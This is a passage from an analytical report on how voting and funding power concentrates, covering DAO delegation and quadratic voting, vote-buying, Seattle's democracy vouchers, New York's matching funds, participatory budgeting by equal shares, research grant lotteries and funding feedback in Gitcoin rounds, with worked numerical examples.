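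Low turnout may not be inevitable. In *Democracy for DAOs*, Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet (2025) followed 14 DAOs on the Internet Computer, a rival platform to Ethereum, for 20 months and found that participation held steady or rose. One of the three researchers works for the organisation that develops the Internet Computer, and comparing platforms can't isolate the effect of the voting rules.

### Owners who can't vote

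Some owners don't vote because their tokens are on exchanges or in lending services, which hold customers' tokens in their own accounts. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 DAOs in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, 36 of which require owners to register before voting. On average, owners had registered only 21% of eligible tokens. Many of the rest were in exchange or lending accounts, and in 14 of the 36 DAOs, these accounts held more tokens than all registered voters combined.

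Letting the exchanges vote could make matters worse. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote on Uniswap in 2022, the protests were so strong that it withdrew and called the registration a mistake. Pahari and colleagues suggest that exchanges instead pass the votes on to their customers, as stockbrokers can.

Rules against takeovers can also concentrate votes. Some DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens, a stricter version of the East India Company's waiting period. Pahari and colleagues found no case of an attacker buying control of a DAO that did this. But on Curve, an exchange, owners must lock their tokens for four years to get the most votes and the largest share of the profits. Many instead give their tokens to Convex, a company that locks them, passes on most of the profits and gives the owners a substitute they can sell at any time. Convex keeps the votes and now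 controls 53% of the voting power on Curve. Similar companies control 57% on Angle and 65% on Balancer.

### How few people it takes to win

Most large DAOs let token owners delegate their votes, and on Compound and Uniswap owners must name a delegate, who can be themselves, before their tokens count. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) reports that the Gini coefficient on Compound was 0.998 among token owners, 0.987 among delegates and 0.964 among delegates who had voted at least once.

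The Gini coefficients don't show that voting spreads power more evenly than ownership. Each group excludes many accounts with almost nothing, which lowers the Gini even if the largest accounts are just as dominant. The number of delegates needed to outvote all the others is a more useful measure. It was eight on Compound, 11 on Uniswap and 18 on ENS, which runs a naming service for Ethereum accounts.

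Votes in these well-known DAOs may be less concentrated than in most. Madhwal and colleagues had data on delegates for 52 DAOs, and the median DAO had two delegates. The largest delegate typically held 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held 98%. In 24 of 38 DAOs, the largest delegate could meet the minimum turnout alone, though a proposal might still need other support to pass. DAOs with a higher market value had more owners and delegates, but Madhwal and colleagues found no clear sign that votes in those DAOs were less concentrated.

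Voters with enough votes to decide a result do not necessarily use them to do so. Fritsch and colleagues found that large and small delegates disagreed on only six of 84 Compound proposals and one of ten on Uniswap. But both DAOs hold informal polls first and drop proposals that do badly, so the largest holders may already have prevailed before the formal vote. Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (*The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, 2023) found that in about 20% of DAOs, the project's own contributors had decided at least one proposal by themselves.

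Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025) prove in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* that when holdings differ, quadratic voting always reduces the largest holder's share of the votes and raises the smallest holder's. But the largest holder can still have a majority. Suppose five people hold 81, 16, 1, 1 and 1 tokens. Under quadratic voting they have 9, 4, 1, 1 and 1 votes. The largest holder's share falls from 81% to 56%, which is still enough to win every time. The second largest holder's share rises the most, from 16% to 25%, but that holder still can't change a result.

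### How delegates gather votes

Delegation lets people take part even if they don't have time to study every proposal. It also favors well-known delegates, because token owners can only choose delegates they have heard of. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) cites research on Uniswap in which delegates linked to major venture capital firms attracted a disproportionate number of votes, as did delegates whose earlier proposals had passed. A successful record may be a good reason to trust someone, so this pattern may be only partly a Matthew effect.

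In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest delegates had at least 5 percentage points more of the voting power than the ten largest direct voters. The gap was widest at Gitcoin, at 19.5 points, and negligible in about 40% of the DAOs with delegation. The 0x Protocol, which lets an owner divide votes among several delegates, was the only DAO where delegation made power less concentrated.

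Large holders can also spread power by delegating their votes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz delegated more than half of its votes on Compound and Uniswap, about half of them to university clubs, and promised not to take them back for at least six months however the delegates voted. In February 2023, Uniswap voted on an expansion plan that relied on software from a company called Wormhole. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in a competitor, LayerZero, and voted against the plan. Several of its delegates voted in favour, and the plan passed.

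Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) prove in *DAO Decentralization* that delegation by inactive owners makes power less concentrated as long as no delegate's bloc becomes larger than the original bloc of non-voters. But their measure treats all non-voters as a single bloc. Unlike a delegate, people who ignore a vote can't use their combined weight to get something they want.

Quadratic voting has no good way to handle delegates. Suppose 50 members with 100 tokens each choose the same delegate. If the rule takes the square root of each member's tokens, the delegate has 500 votes, five times as many as a member with 10,000 tokens, and nothing limits how many votes the most popular delegate can collect. If the rule takes the square root of the delegate's total instead, the delegate has only 71 votes, and the 50 members lose six sevenths of their influence by delegating.

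### A party with one vote each

From 2010, members of Germany's Pirate Party voted on policy through a website called LiquidFeedback. Each member had one vote and could delegate it on all subjects, one subject or a single question. Delegates could pass these votes on, and members could take their own votes back at any time. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the records of 13,836 users up to November 2013.

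Most members received no delegations, while a few "super-voters" received many, and the Gini coefficient for delegations rose over time. At first, small groups of members often delegated to one another. Later, more of the votes went to super-voters who didn't delegate back. Shared opinions explain little of this pattern, since members had agreed with their future delegate on 61% of votes before delegating, compared with 51% for two members picked at random.

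The super-voters changed fewer results than their critics feared. When Kling and colleagues removed all the delegated votes, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. Super-voters tended to side with the majority, and on average, powerful users reversed only about a third of the results they could have. Kling and colleagues suggest that public scrutiny and the threat of losing delegations restrained them, but warn that this restraint might not last.

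The calculation also assumes that members who delegated would otherwise not have voted. If they had voted themselves, more results might have been different. The super-voters also caused a dispute over whether the system was democratic, after which many users became inactive.

### Naming two delegates

A cap on how many votes one delegate may hold would be easy to evade, because followers could copy the delegate's ballot. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) proposes a voluntary alternative. Members who trust more than one person can name two delegates, and the system gives the vote to whichever holds fewer votes.

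Suppose A, B and C vote for themselves and six others delegate their votes, each with A as their first choice. Ties go to the first choice.

| Member | Acceptable delegates | Vote goes to | Votes of A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A | 2, 1, 1 |
| 2 | A, B | B | 2, 2, 1 |
| 3 | A, C | C | 2, 2, 2 |
| 4 | A, B | A | 3, 2, 2 |
| 5 | A, C | C | 3, 2, 3 |
| 6 | A, B | B | 3, 3, 3 |

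If each had named only a first choice, A would have seven votes, and B and C one each.

Gölz and colleagues model a growing community whose members join one at a time. With probability d, a newcomer delegates to an earlier member picked at random, and otherwise votes in person. Delegates with more votes tend to gain more, even though newcomers ignore popularity, because a vote delegated to one of their followers passes on to them. A delegate who controls 40% of the votes therefore has a 40% chance of getting the next delegated vote, as in Pólya's urn. If newcomers instead name two members and the system picks the delegate with fewer votes, the largest delegate gets the vote only when both names lead to them, which for a delegate with 40% of the votes has a 16% chance (40% of 40%).

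After t members have joined, the bounds on the largest delegate's votes are:

- with one name, an expected number that grows at least as fast as t^d
- with two names, log₂(ln t) plus an amount that stays within fixed limits, with a probability that approaches 1

If half of newcomers delegate, the first member can expect about 113 votes in a community of 10,000 and 1,128 in a community of a million. With two names per delegator, the part of the formula that grows with community size rises only from 3.2 to 3.8.

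These proofs cover newcomers who choose at random, which is generous to the proposal. To model fame, Gölz and colleagues made the chance of being named proportional to

(number of times others have already named the person + 1)^γ

where γ works like the feedback exponent. In simulations with 5,000 members, two names helped nearly as much when γ was 1 as when it was 0. At γ = 2 they made almost no difference, because 99% of delegators named the same person twice and nearly all of those named the leader. Sorkin's urn model has the same weakness.

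When popularity effects are moderate, letting members name two possible delegates looks useful and easy to carry out. A third name added little, and the benefit remained when only some members gave two. Choosing between the names at random didn't work, so the improvement comes from picking the delegate with fewer votes. But all of this evidence comes from simulated members. Real members might refuse to name a second choice, and privacy rules prevented the Pirate Party from sharing its data for a test.

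### Buying votes

Giving small token holders more votes can make them a better target for bribes. Austgen and colleagues prove that a briber with a fixed budget can buy a larger share of the vote under quadratic voting than with one vote per token. This requires that quadratic voting increase the bribed voters' share of the vote and that they not ask for more money as a result.

Suppose 100 members hold 100 tokens each and one member holds 6,400. A briber needs more than half of all votes and can buy anyone's vote for $5. The exception is the first row, where the large holder refuses to sell.

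| | One vote per token | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Large holder refuses | 83 people, $415 | 55 people, $275 |
| Large holder accepts | 20 people, $100 | 48 people, $240 |

In the first row, quadratic voting cuts the cost of bribery by a third, but it also raises each small member's share of the vote by 52%. If small members raised their price by the same proportion, to about $7.60, the briber would have to pay $418 and the saving would disappear. Members who care about the result may well do this, but most DAOs have many members who normally ignore votes, and they probably won't.

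Austgen and colleagues present their condition as necessary and sufficient, but the second row shows a limit that the theorem leaves out. If the large holder will also sell votes, quadratic voting makes bribery more expensive, so its effect depends on whose votes can be bought cheaply.

In ordinary elections, a secret ballot protects against bribery because the buyer can't check how people voted, but most DAO votes are public. Austgen and colleagues built a prototype of a system that secretly pays people only if they vote as instructed. They didn't consider it a threat to the DAOs of 2023, because a briber could simply approach a few large holders instead, but they expected the danger to grow if voting power became more widely spread.

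### What large holders know

Reducing a large holder's influence has another possible cost if that person knows more than the others. Suppose a DAO must choose between two software upgrades, one of which is better for everybody. One member holds 16 tokens and nine hold one each. With one vote per token, the large holder decides alone. Under quadratic voting, the large holder has four votes out of 13. If everyone judges independently, the chance of choosing the better upgrade is:

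| Large holder is right | Each small holder is right | One vote per token | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% of the time | 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 83% |

Quadratic voting does better when everyone knows about the same, because it combines more opinions. It does worse when the small holders are only guessing. A standard result in voting theory says that each person's vote should have a weight proportional to

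ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the person is right. In the second row, the large holder's vote should count 5.4 times as much as a small holder's. Quadratic voting makes it count four times as much, and one vote per token 16 times. In the first row, all ten votes should be equal.

Tokens don't measure knowledge, so no rule based only on tokens can weight votes by knowledge. People with more at stake have more reason to study a proposal, and quadratic voting weakens that incentive by making their votes less likely to affect the outcome. But an expert's knowledge helps the group only if the expert wants what the group wants. Andreessen Horowitz probably knew more than most voters about the software Uniswap was choosing, but it also owned part of one of the suppliers.

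### Optimism's two houses

Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, gives token holders and experts separate houses. Owners of its OP token vote in the Token House, where holding more tokens gives them more votes. Experts vote in the Citizens' House, where each member has one vote. The Citizens' House is best known for retroactive funding, which pays projects for what they have already achieved. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) studied the voting after four rounds had distributed more than $100 million. By then, Optimism had set aside another $1.3 billion.

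The organisation selects a small group of voters, known as badgeholders, for their reputation. In the fourth round, 108 of them divided 8 million tokens among 229 projects. Each badgeholder had an equal vote, but nobody else could vote, so much of the power lay in choosing the badgeholders. Attention also remained scarce. Spending one hour on each project would have taken a badgeholder almost six working weeks, so they had good reason to start with familiar names.

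Optimism changed the voting rule every round. The first round used the square root of the points each badgeholder gave to a project, which favoured people who spread their votes. A badgeholder who put 100 points on one project gave it a weight of 10, while one who put 25 points on each of four projects gave them a combined weight of 20. If these were the only two voters, the one who spread their points would have directed two thirds of the money. The second round removed this advantage by dividing the money in proportion to the points.

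The third round based each project's funding on the median amount given by the badgeholders who supported it, as long as there were enough of them. A project that received 5 points from each of 80 people therefore got no more funding than one that received 5 points from each of 20. Quadratic funding would have strongly favoured the first project. The fourth round still used a median, but it limited how much one project could receive and eliminated projects that would have received very little.

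Briman and colleagues object that badgeholders could gain from voting dishonestly under all four rules. Suppose two people divide money between two projects in proportion to their votes. One wants a 75/25 split and the other wants 0/100, so the result is 37.5/62.5. If the first person asks for 100/0 instead, the result is 50/50, which is closer to the 75/25 split they want.

The proposed replacement also starts from each project's median vote. Since the medians may not add up to the whole budget, the rule adds artificial ballots and adjusts them until the medians do. When there are more than two projects, no badgeholder can get a result closer to their own preference by misreporting it. In simulations with data from the fourth round, this rule was also the hardest to manipulate through bribery or by removing voters. Its results were about as unequal as those of the median rules Optimism had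 already used, and about as close to an assumed correct division.

The proposed rule wouldn't necessarily spread money more widely. If two badgeholders want to give everything to one project and a third badgeholder wants to give everything to another, it gives the first project the whole budget, whereas proportional division would give the second project a third of it. Briman and colleagues even count a high Gini coefficient in the rule's favour, because Optimism wants to reward impact rather than share money equally. Optimism has also tried letting badgeholders vote on how to measure impact instead of on the projects themselves. That could reduce the advantage of a familiar name, but only if the chosen measures don't simply count a project's existing users.

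## Evidence from campaign vouchers, city budgets and research funding

Cities and research funders know who their voters and applicants are, so one person can't easily pose as many. Researchers can also compare a city that adopts a new rule with similar cities that don't. Few of the programmes in this section use a quadratic formula, but several try to do what its supporters want and give people with little money or fame a larger say.

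### Seattle's vouchers

Since 2017, Seattle has sent every registered voter four $25 vouchers in regular city election years. Voters can give them all to one candidate for city office or divide them among several, and the city pays the candidates from a property tax. To qualify, candidates must collect signatures and $10 donations from residents. They must also accept a spending cap and lower limits on private donations.

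Like the credits in quadratic voting, the vouchers are distributed equally, but they are counted without a square root. A candidate with twice as many supporters gets twice as much voucher money, whereas quadratic funding would pay about four times as much.

Griffith and Noonen (2022), in *The effects of public campaign funding*, estimated how Seattle's voucher programme affected city council races in 2017 and 2019. They compared changes in Seattle with changes over the same years in other large cities in Washington and California. This method removes any rise in donations common to all the cities and leaves the part specific to Seattle. The estimate for small gifts comes from the University of Washington (2022), where both economists worked on the study.

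| Outcome per race | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Total contributions | +53% |
| Number of donors | +350% |
| Money from gifts under $200 | +270% |
| Number of candidates | +86% |

There were 4.5 times as many donors and 1.53 times as much money, so the average donor gave about two thirds less. Incumbents also won much less often. The vouchers may have replaced some private giving, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

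These figures reflect other changes as well as the vouchers. The ballot initiative that created the programme also barred gifts from lobbyists and city contractors, and the limit on private gifts fell from $700 to $500 in 2017. In 2015, Seattle had also stopped electing its whole council citywide, which might have attracted new candidates by itself.

### Who gives

Donations to Seattle's mayoral candidates became less concentrated among donors after the city extended vouchers to that race. *2025 Election Report* (Barnett, Grow and colleagues, 2026), by the city's elections staff, groups donations by size and counts vouchers as gifts from the people who used them. Gifts of $400 or more supplied 57% of the money in 2017, before the extension, and 28% in 2025. The number of donors tripled to about 27,000. Assuming everyone in a size bracket gave that bracket's average, the Gini coefficient among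 donors fell from about 0.47 to 0.40.

Most residents still did not use their vouchers. According to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*, the city mailed about 517,000 voucher packets and 45,773 residents used them, or about 9%. Although every recipient had the same $100 to give, the Gini coefficient for voucher use across all recipients was about 0.91. Candidates received $3.7 million of the $9 million set aside for them, and running the programme cost another $1.9 million.

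Residents could not have used every voucher, because candidates can accept them only up to a cap. Participation is also high by American standards (Sundberg, 2025, *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing*). Only 1.7% of Seattle's adults donated in 2015.

Researchers disagree about whether the new donors are more like the rest of the city. The sociologists Brian McCabe and Jennifer Heerwig compared voucher users with cash donors in 2017 and concluded that vouchers had made the donor pool more equal. Yorgason (2024), in *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors*, objects to comparing donors within a single year. Some poorer cash donors from earlier years switched to vouchers, while richer donors tended to keep giving cash. Voucher users would then look poorer than cash donors even if nobody new had taken part.

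Yorgason instead followed 146,626 people registered in Seattle at all nine city elections from 2005 to 2021. Participation rose in every group, but most among groups that already gave more than their share, such as white people, Democrats, frequent voters and people with higher incomes. For every 100 new donors in the second-lowest tenth by income, there were 117 in the second-highest. Even among frequent voters, richer people were more likely to use vouchers, so lack of money can't be the only reason people don't donate.

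Both findings can be true. Suppose 40 of 1,000 richer residents and 20 of 1,000 poorer ones donated before the vouchers, and 120 and 90 donated afterwards. The richer group gained more donors, 80 against 70, but its share of all donors fell from 67% to 57%. Yorgason found that voucher users were less wealthy than cash donors, but no more representative in race, age, party or past voting. The study covers only people who had been registered for sixteen years, so it leaves out young people and newcomers, although Yorgason found similar gaps among those it excluded.

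More publicity may not help much. In an experiment described in *If We Build It, Only Some Will Come*, Henderson and Han found that extra outreach raised participation mainly among groups that were already overrepresented.

### Which candidates receive the money

Vouchers can make a race closer without spreading money across many candidates. In the 2025 mayoral race, Katie Wilson, who had never held office, challenged the incumbent, Bruce Harrell. The table uses the totals for all eight candidates in Barnett and colleagues' report and shows the effect of subtracting the vouchers.

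| Share of candidates' money | Without vouchers | With vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest candidate | 61% | 43% |
| Two largest candidates | 82% | 80% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Wilson got 78% of her campaign money from vouchers and won by about 2,000 votes out of 277,000. Five of the eight candidates got no voucher money. Subtracting the voucher money to estimate the effect of the vouchers exaggerates that effect if some voters would otherwise have given cash.

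In other races, how evenly the money was divided depended on which candidates qualified for vouchers. All four candidates for the District 2 council seat qualified, and the best-funded received 37% of the money. In the race for Position 8, only the incumbent qualified. She received all of the voucher money and 91% of the total, and won with 81% of the vote. A programme that helps challengers can therefore strengthen an incumbent when no challenger qualifies.

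Three of the four incumbents on the November ballot lost. Each seat still has only one winner, so vouchers can't spread the win among candidates, but they can make incumbents easier to replace. This finding doesn't transfer easily to markets, because a dominant company starts each year with its existing customers, whereas every candidate starts an election with no votes.

### Money that goes round the candidates

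In August 2025, 59% of Seattle's voters chose to renew the programme for ten years. The Seattle Times editorial board had opposed it because big donors could still pay for their own advertising. American courts don't allow cities to limit this spending unless the spenders coordinate with a candidate.

Outside spending has grown faster than candidates' own fundraising. According to Barnett and colleagues, outside spending in citywide races equaled 17% of contributions to candidates in 2013, 28% in 2017, 50% in 2021 and 62% ($3.4 million) in 2025. Measuring concentration only among gifts to candidates therefore leaves out a growing part of the money.

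The vouchers may not have caused the rise in Seattle's outside spending. Grimes (2025), in *In Seattle Elections, Dark Money Follows Competition, Not Democracy Vouchers*, reports that outside spending rose as much or more in Oakland, San Diego and Spokane. In a preliminary analysis, Heerwig and Anna Campbell found no increase from the vouchers after adjusting for how competitive the races were. But Griffith and Noonen found that the programme brought in more candidates and weakened incumbents. If closer races attract outside money, adjusting for competition would hide any increase that the vouchers caused by making races closer. Grimes, whose organisation led the design of the programme, accepts that this indirect effect is possible.

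Seattle's rules can make the problem worse. When outside groups spend heavily on one candidate, the others may get permission to raise more money, but only in cash, so people who can write cheques matter more again. Stephen Paolini, a political consultant in Seattle, suggested to Sundberg that candidates be allowed to keep collecting vouchers.

### Matching small gifts in New York

In New York City, donors must spend their own money to direct public funds. Reinvent Albany's *Watchdogs Commend NYC Campaign Finance Board For Upholding High Standard* (2025) explains that the city adds eight dollars for every dollar of a small contribution, up to $250, and limits what participating candidates may spend. Someone who can spare $250 therefore directs $2,000 of public money, while someone who can spare only $10 directs $80. In Seattle, both would have the same $100 in vouchers. But New York's match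 is proportional to a candidate's small donations, so it doesn't give popular candidates the extra advantage that quadratic funding would.

More than 240,000 New Yorkers gave to participating campaigns in the 2025 elections, according to the NYC Campaign Finance Board (2026), which runs the programme. Outside groups spent a record $83 million. The board reports that 84% of the outside money spent supporting candidates went to those who lost. Money therefore doesn't guarantee victory, but it may still have an effect, since groups may spend most on candidates who are already in trouble.

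A voluntary programme can also lose the candidates it helped elect. Mayor Zohran Mamdani won office in 2025 with matching funds. *Mamdani raises $304,000 in first reelection filing* (Donaldson and McDonough, 2026) reports that he plans to leave the programme for his 2029 campaign after bringing in large contributions. Common Cause NY (2026), a group that campaigns for public financing, asked him to reconsider. A nationally known candidate can raise private money that an unknown challenger can't, so the programme's rules would restrain only the challenger.

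Campaign giving in New York State was more unequal to begin with. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that supports public financing, calculated that the 200 largest donors gave candidates almost $16 million in 2022, while all 206,000 small donors gave $13.5 million. That is an average of about $80,000 per large donor and $66 per small donor. An eight-to-one match on every small gift would have given candidates another $108 million.

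New York State's matching programme began with the 2024 legislative races. The state added $8 to $12 of public money for each dollar of gifts up to $250. City & State New York (2025) reports that 328 candidates signed up and 192 qualified. According to Sludge (2025), the number of small donors who gave to candidates in their own district doubled compared with the two previous elections. Large gifts also made up a smaller share of candidates' money than in 2020, according to WSHU's *State campaign finance match program combats megadonor influence* (2025).

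In 2026 the match covered candidates for governor and other statewide offices for the first time. According to the Post-Journal's *Local GOP benefits from state campaign financing* (2026), a candidate can receive at most $3.5 million for a statewide office, $375,000 for the state Senate and $175,000 for the Assembly. These limits work like a matching cap.

But large donors can avoid the limits on gifts to candidates. NYPIRG (2026), a campaign group, found that one person can give a party committee up to $138,600, and that the committee can pass any amount on to a candidate. These committees collected nearly $117 million in contributions between 2022 and mid-2026. Small donors can thus supply a larger share of a candidate's direct donations while large donors keep much of their influence through the party.

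### Dividing a city's budget

Many cities use participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and choose projects for part of the public budget. Most count the votes for each project and fund the most popular ones until the money runs out. A majority that votes for the same projects can then decide how all of this money is spent.

Suppose a city has $100,000 for projects that cost $10,000 each. Sixty residents each vote for the same ten projects in the east of the city, and 40 each vote for the same ten in the west. Every eastern project gets 60 votes and every western project gets 40, so the city funds all ten eastern projects and no western ones.

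The computer scientists Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron (2021), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, developed a rule that avoids this, now called the Method of Equal Shares. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Find the projects whose supporters have enough money left between them to pay the full cost.
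3. Fund the one that costs each supporter least, and split its cost equally among them. Anyone with too little left pays what they have, and the others cover the rest.
4. Repeat until no group of supporters can afford another project.

In the example, each resident gets $1,000. An A project costs each of its 60 supporters about $167, so they can afford six with their combined $60,000. A B project costs each of its 40 supporters $250, so they can afford four. The majority's share of the projects falls from 100% to 60%, the same as its share of the voters.

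The money doesn't always divide evenly. If 65 residents support the A projects and 35 support the B projects, the first group can afford six and the second three, which leaves $10,000 unspent. One common solution is to raise everyone's share on paper until another project becomes affordable. The A supporters can pay for a seventh project once each has about $1,077, while the B supporters would need about $1,143 each for a fourth, so the last project goes to the A supporters.

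Equal shares protects a minority only if its members vote for the same projects. If each of the 40 residents had voted for a different project, none of them could have funded it with $1,000. Connection-oriented quadratic funding, by contrast, pays no match for a project whose donors all belong to one group. A city that wants every neighbourhood to get something has reason to prefer equal shares, while a sponsor worried about coordinated donors might prefer connection-oriented funding.

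The rule also removes part of the advantage of fame, because extra votes reduce each supporter's share of a project's cost but never bring the project more money than it costs.

In 2023 the Polish town of Wieliczka became the first to use the method of equal shares, allocating a million zlotys to environmental projects. The Swiss city of Aarau used it the same year to divide 50,000 francs among 17 projects, where a simple vote count would have funded seven. This is partly because a vote count can spend most of a budget on a few expensive favourites, while equal shares makes their supporters pay for them from their own shares of the budget. Funding more projects doesn't prove that the money reached more people, because several small projects may serve the same residents.

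People who don't vote get no share, so low turnout limits the method as it limits Seattle's vouchers. The method also doesn't apply directly to a market, where buyers spend unequal amounts of their own money and a popular seller can keep growing. It suits a matching pool better, provided that projects ask for fixed sums and organisers can identify the voters.

### Drawing lots for research grants

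A research funder can reduce the advantage of a famous name by leaving some decisions to chance. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak applications, may fund a few outstanding ones, and then draw lots among the rest. A past grant can still help someone get into the draw, but it doesn't improve their chances once they are in it.

A lottery doesn't make one round of grants any less concentrated. If 100 equally good researchers apply for 20 equal grants, 20 people get everything whether reviewers or lots choose them, and the Gini coefficient is 0.80. The difference appears over several rounds:

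| After five rounds | Researchers with at least one grant | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers choose the same 20 every time | 20 | 0.80 |
| Lots decide each round | about 67 | about 0.48 |

The second row assumes that all the losers keep applying. In the studies of early grants, narrow losers applied less often than narrow winners, and a lottery would change this only if it discouraged losers less. A funder could tell losers that they were good enough but unlucky, which is more likely to be true after a lottery.

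Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to award its Explorer grants, which support unusual ideas. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed applicants and found that 63% accepted the method for these grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% favoured it for other kinds of grant. Winners were more supportive, and most applicants said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications.

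The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022 and has since reported a wider mix of successful applicants and institutions. Other factors may have contributed, including a change in who applied. To find out whether funding became less concentrated, the academy would have to follow the same researchers over several years and count their grants from other funders too.

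Lotteries work best where reviewers can't tell good applications apart, because otherwise a draw gives money to worse projects. A lottery also requires one body to control the prize, so it can allocate a science funder's grants but not a company's customers.

### Scientists who fund one another

The computer scientist Johan Bollen has proposed abolishing most grant applications. In *From funding agencies to scientific agency*, Bollen, Crandall and colleagues (2014) suggest giving every scientist the same sum each year and requiring them to give a fixed fraction of everything they received the year before to other scientists of their choice. Researchers would save the time they now spend writing and reviewing applications, and funding would depend on the judgment of the whole field instead of a few reviewers.

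Suppose ten scientists each receive $100,000 a year in new money and must pass on half of everything they receive to colleagues. Once the payments settle down, the ten receive a total of $2 million a year, half of it new money and half from one another. They pass on $1 million and spend the other $1 million on research, an average of $100,000 each. A scientist whom nobody supports has $50,000 to spend, half the average.

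Now suppose the other nine give everything they pass on to one star, who receives S dollars a year. Then

S = 100,000 + ½ × (2,000,000 − S)

so S is about $733,000. After passing on half, the star has $367,000 to spend, or 37% of the research money. The limit falls towards a third as the number of scientists grows, because a star with more money also has to give more away. An ordinary committee has no such limit and could give one person everything.

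The equal payment also reduces inequality lower down. Adding the same sum to everyone's income doesn't change the gaps between people, but it makes them smaller relative to average income. When half of all income comes from colleagues, the Gini coefficient for research money is half the coefficient for donations, so 0.90 for donations would mean 0.45 for research money. If scientists had to pass on 80% instead, the coefficient for research money would be 0.72, and a scientist without supporters would have only a fifth of the average income.

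But donors may favour people who are already famous. Bollen and colleagues simulated their system by assuming that scientists would give to the people they cited, and the resulting distribution resembled that of grants from the main American science agencies. They took this to suggest that the system could match the results of peer review at much lower cost. The result is less reassuring as evidence that the system would offset the Matthew effect, since citations may already favour famous names. Friends could also agree to fund each other, so the system needs rules against conflicts of interest, much as quadratic funding does.

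Most of the evidence for this proposal still comes from simulations. The proposal limits concentration through the equal payment, not through scientists' choices, and a funder can guarantee that payment because it supplies all the new money. In a market, customers decide where new money goes, so a newcomer without customers gets nothing unless a tax or a sponsor provides the money.

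## When the correction lasts, reverses or only hides concentration

A matching round can spread money evenly once and still let leaders pull ahead over the years. The money pays for staff, better software and advertising, which help a project attract more donors in the next round.

### When each round feeds the next

Suppose a project's money in each round is proportional to its number of backers to the power b, and its number of backers in the next round is proportional to that money to the power a. If the leader has R times as many backers as its only rival, then in the next round it has

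R^(a × b)

times as many. The product a × b works like the feedback exponent, so leads grow if it is above 1 and shrink if it is below. The table follows two equally good projects that start with 60% and 40% of the backers.

| a × b | Leader's share at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

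These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Under quadratic funding, b is 2 when all gifts are equal, so the last row applies if the number of backers grows in proportion to money (a = 1). With b at 2, leads grow whenever a is above 1/2, meaning that doubling a project's money brings it more than 41% more backers. Under a proportional match, b is 1, so leads grow only if doubling the money more than doubles the backers.

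The square applies only to the match, though. If donations supply half the money, 60% of the backers bring in about 65% of the total. That makes b about 1.5 and raises the threshold for a to about two thirds. A larger matching pool therefore makes it easier for a lead to compound, unless a cap limits the leader.

Below the threshold, feedback can still exaggerate a real difference in quality. Suppose the leader is slightly better and would attract 1.1 times as many backers as its rival if both had the same money. Without feedback, it would have 52% of the backers. With feedback, its share settles at 55% when a × b is 0.5 and at 72% when a × b is 0.9.

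Few people have measured a. The Kickstarter experiment suggests an a of about 0.47. With b at 2, a 60% share would fall to 59.4% after one round. That estimate of a is very uncertain, and it comes from single campaigns, not from what teams do with a grant over several months. The true value of a could easily be on the other side of the threshold.

### How money brings backers

Donors may have a reason to choose the leader even if they don't care about fame. In HackerNoon's *Reviewing the Gitcoin Grants Round 5* (2020), Buterin compares two equally good projects, one with many contributors and one with few. If the first has 100 donors who gave $10 each and the second has ten, a new donor's $10 adds $2,000 to the first project's claim on the matching pool and only $200 to the second's. Donors who want to attract the most matching money pick the first. Buterin thought Gitcoin limited this effect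 by starting every project from zero in each round. But donors who expect last round's winner to be popular again have the same reason to choose it on the first day.

Success in a round can also help a project raise money elsewhere. In *The Signal Is as Important as the Capital*, Gitcoin co-founder Kevin Owocki (2026) gives the example of Coin Center, which lobbies and litigates on cryptocurrency policy. He writes that it raised over $1 million from more than 11,000 contributors between 2020 and 2023, and could then cite that number to other donors as proof of support. He doesn't estimate how much more they gave because of it.

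A project that becomes rich can reward its donors directly. In February 2021 the software company Maskbook launched a cryptocurrency and gave some to everyone who had donated to it in earlier Gitcoin rounds. Buterin's *Gitcoin Grants Round 9* (2021) finds nothing wrong with Maskbook's conduct, but warns that if such rewards became common, people would donate to whichever projects seemed likely to pay them later. He proposed using MACI, software that provides a kind of secret ballot for donations. Secrecy would make it harder for projects to reward their donors, but would not reduce the advantages of advertising and fame.

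### Who keeps winning

Buterin wanted projects to provide an income steady enough to live on, without the same few projects keeping everyone else out. In round 5, held in 2020, funding for technical projects was not very stable. The privacy tool Tornado Cash, which had won the previous round, saw its funding fall from $30,783 to $8,154, and none of the three new leaders had been in the previous top ten. Media projects changed less. The newsletter Week in Ethereum News came first in both rounds, with $16,727 and then $12,195.

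Part of the instability came from the formula. In Buterin's example, a donor can give $10 now, drawing a match of $200, or $5 in each of two rounds. If both rounds are equally busy, each $5 gift draws $141, for a total of $282. But if few other people give to the project in the second round, the second gift may draw only $5. Donors therefore do best by giving in the same round as each other. Gitcoin had offered a way to spread gifts over several rounds, but donors used it for only 120 of more than 8,000 contributions, perhaps because it was inconvenient.

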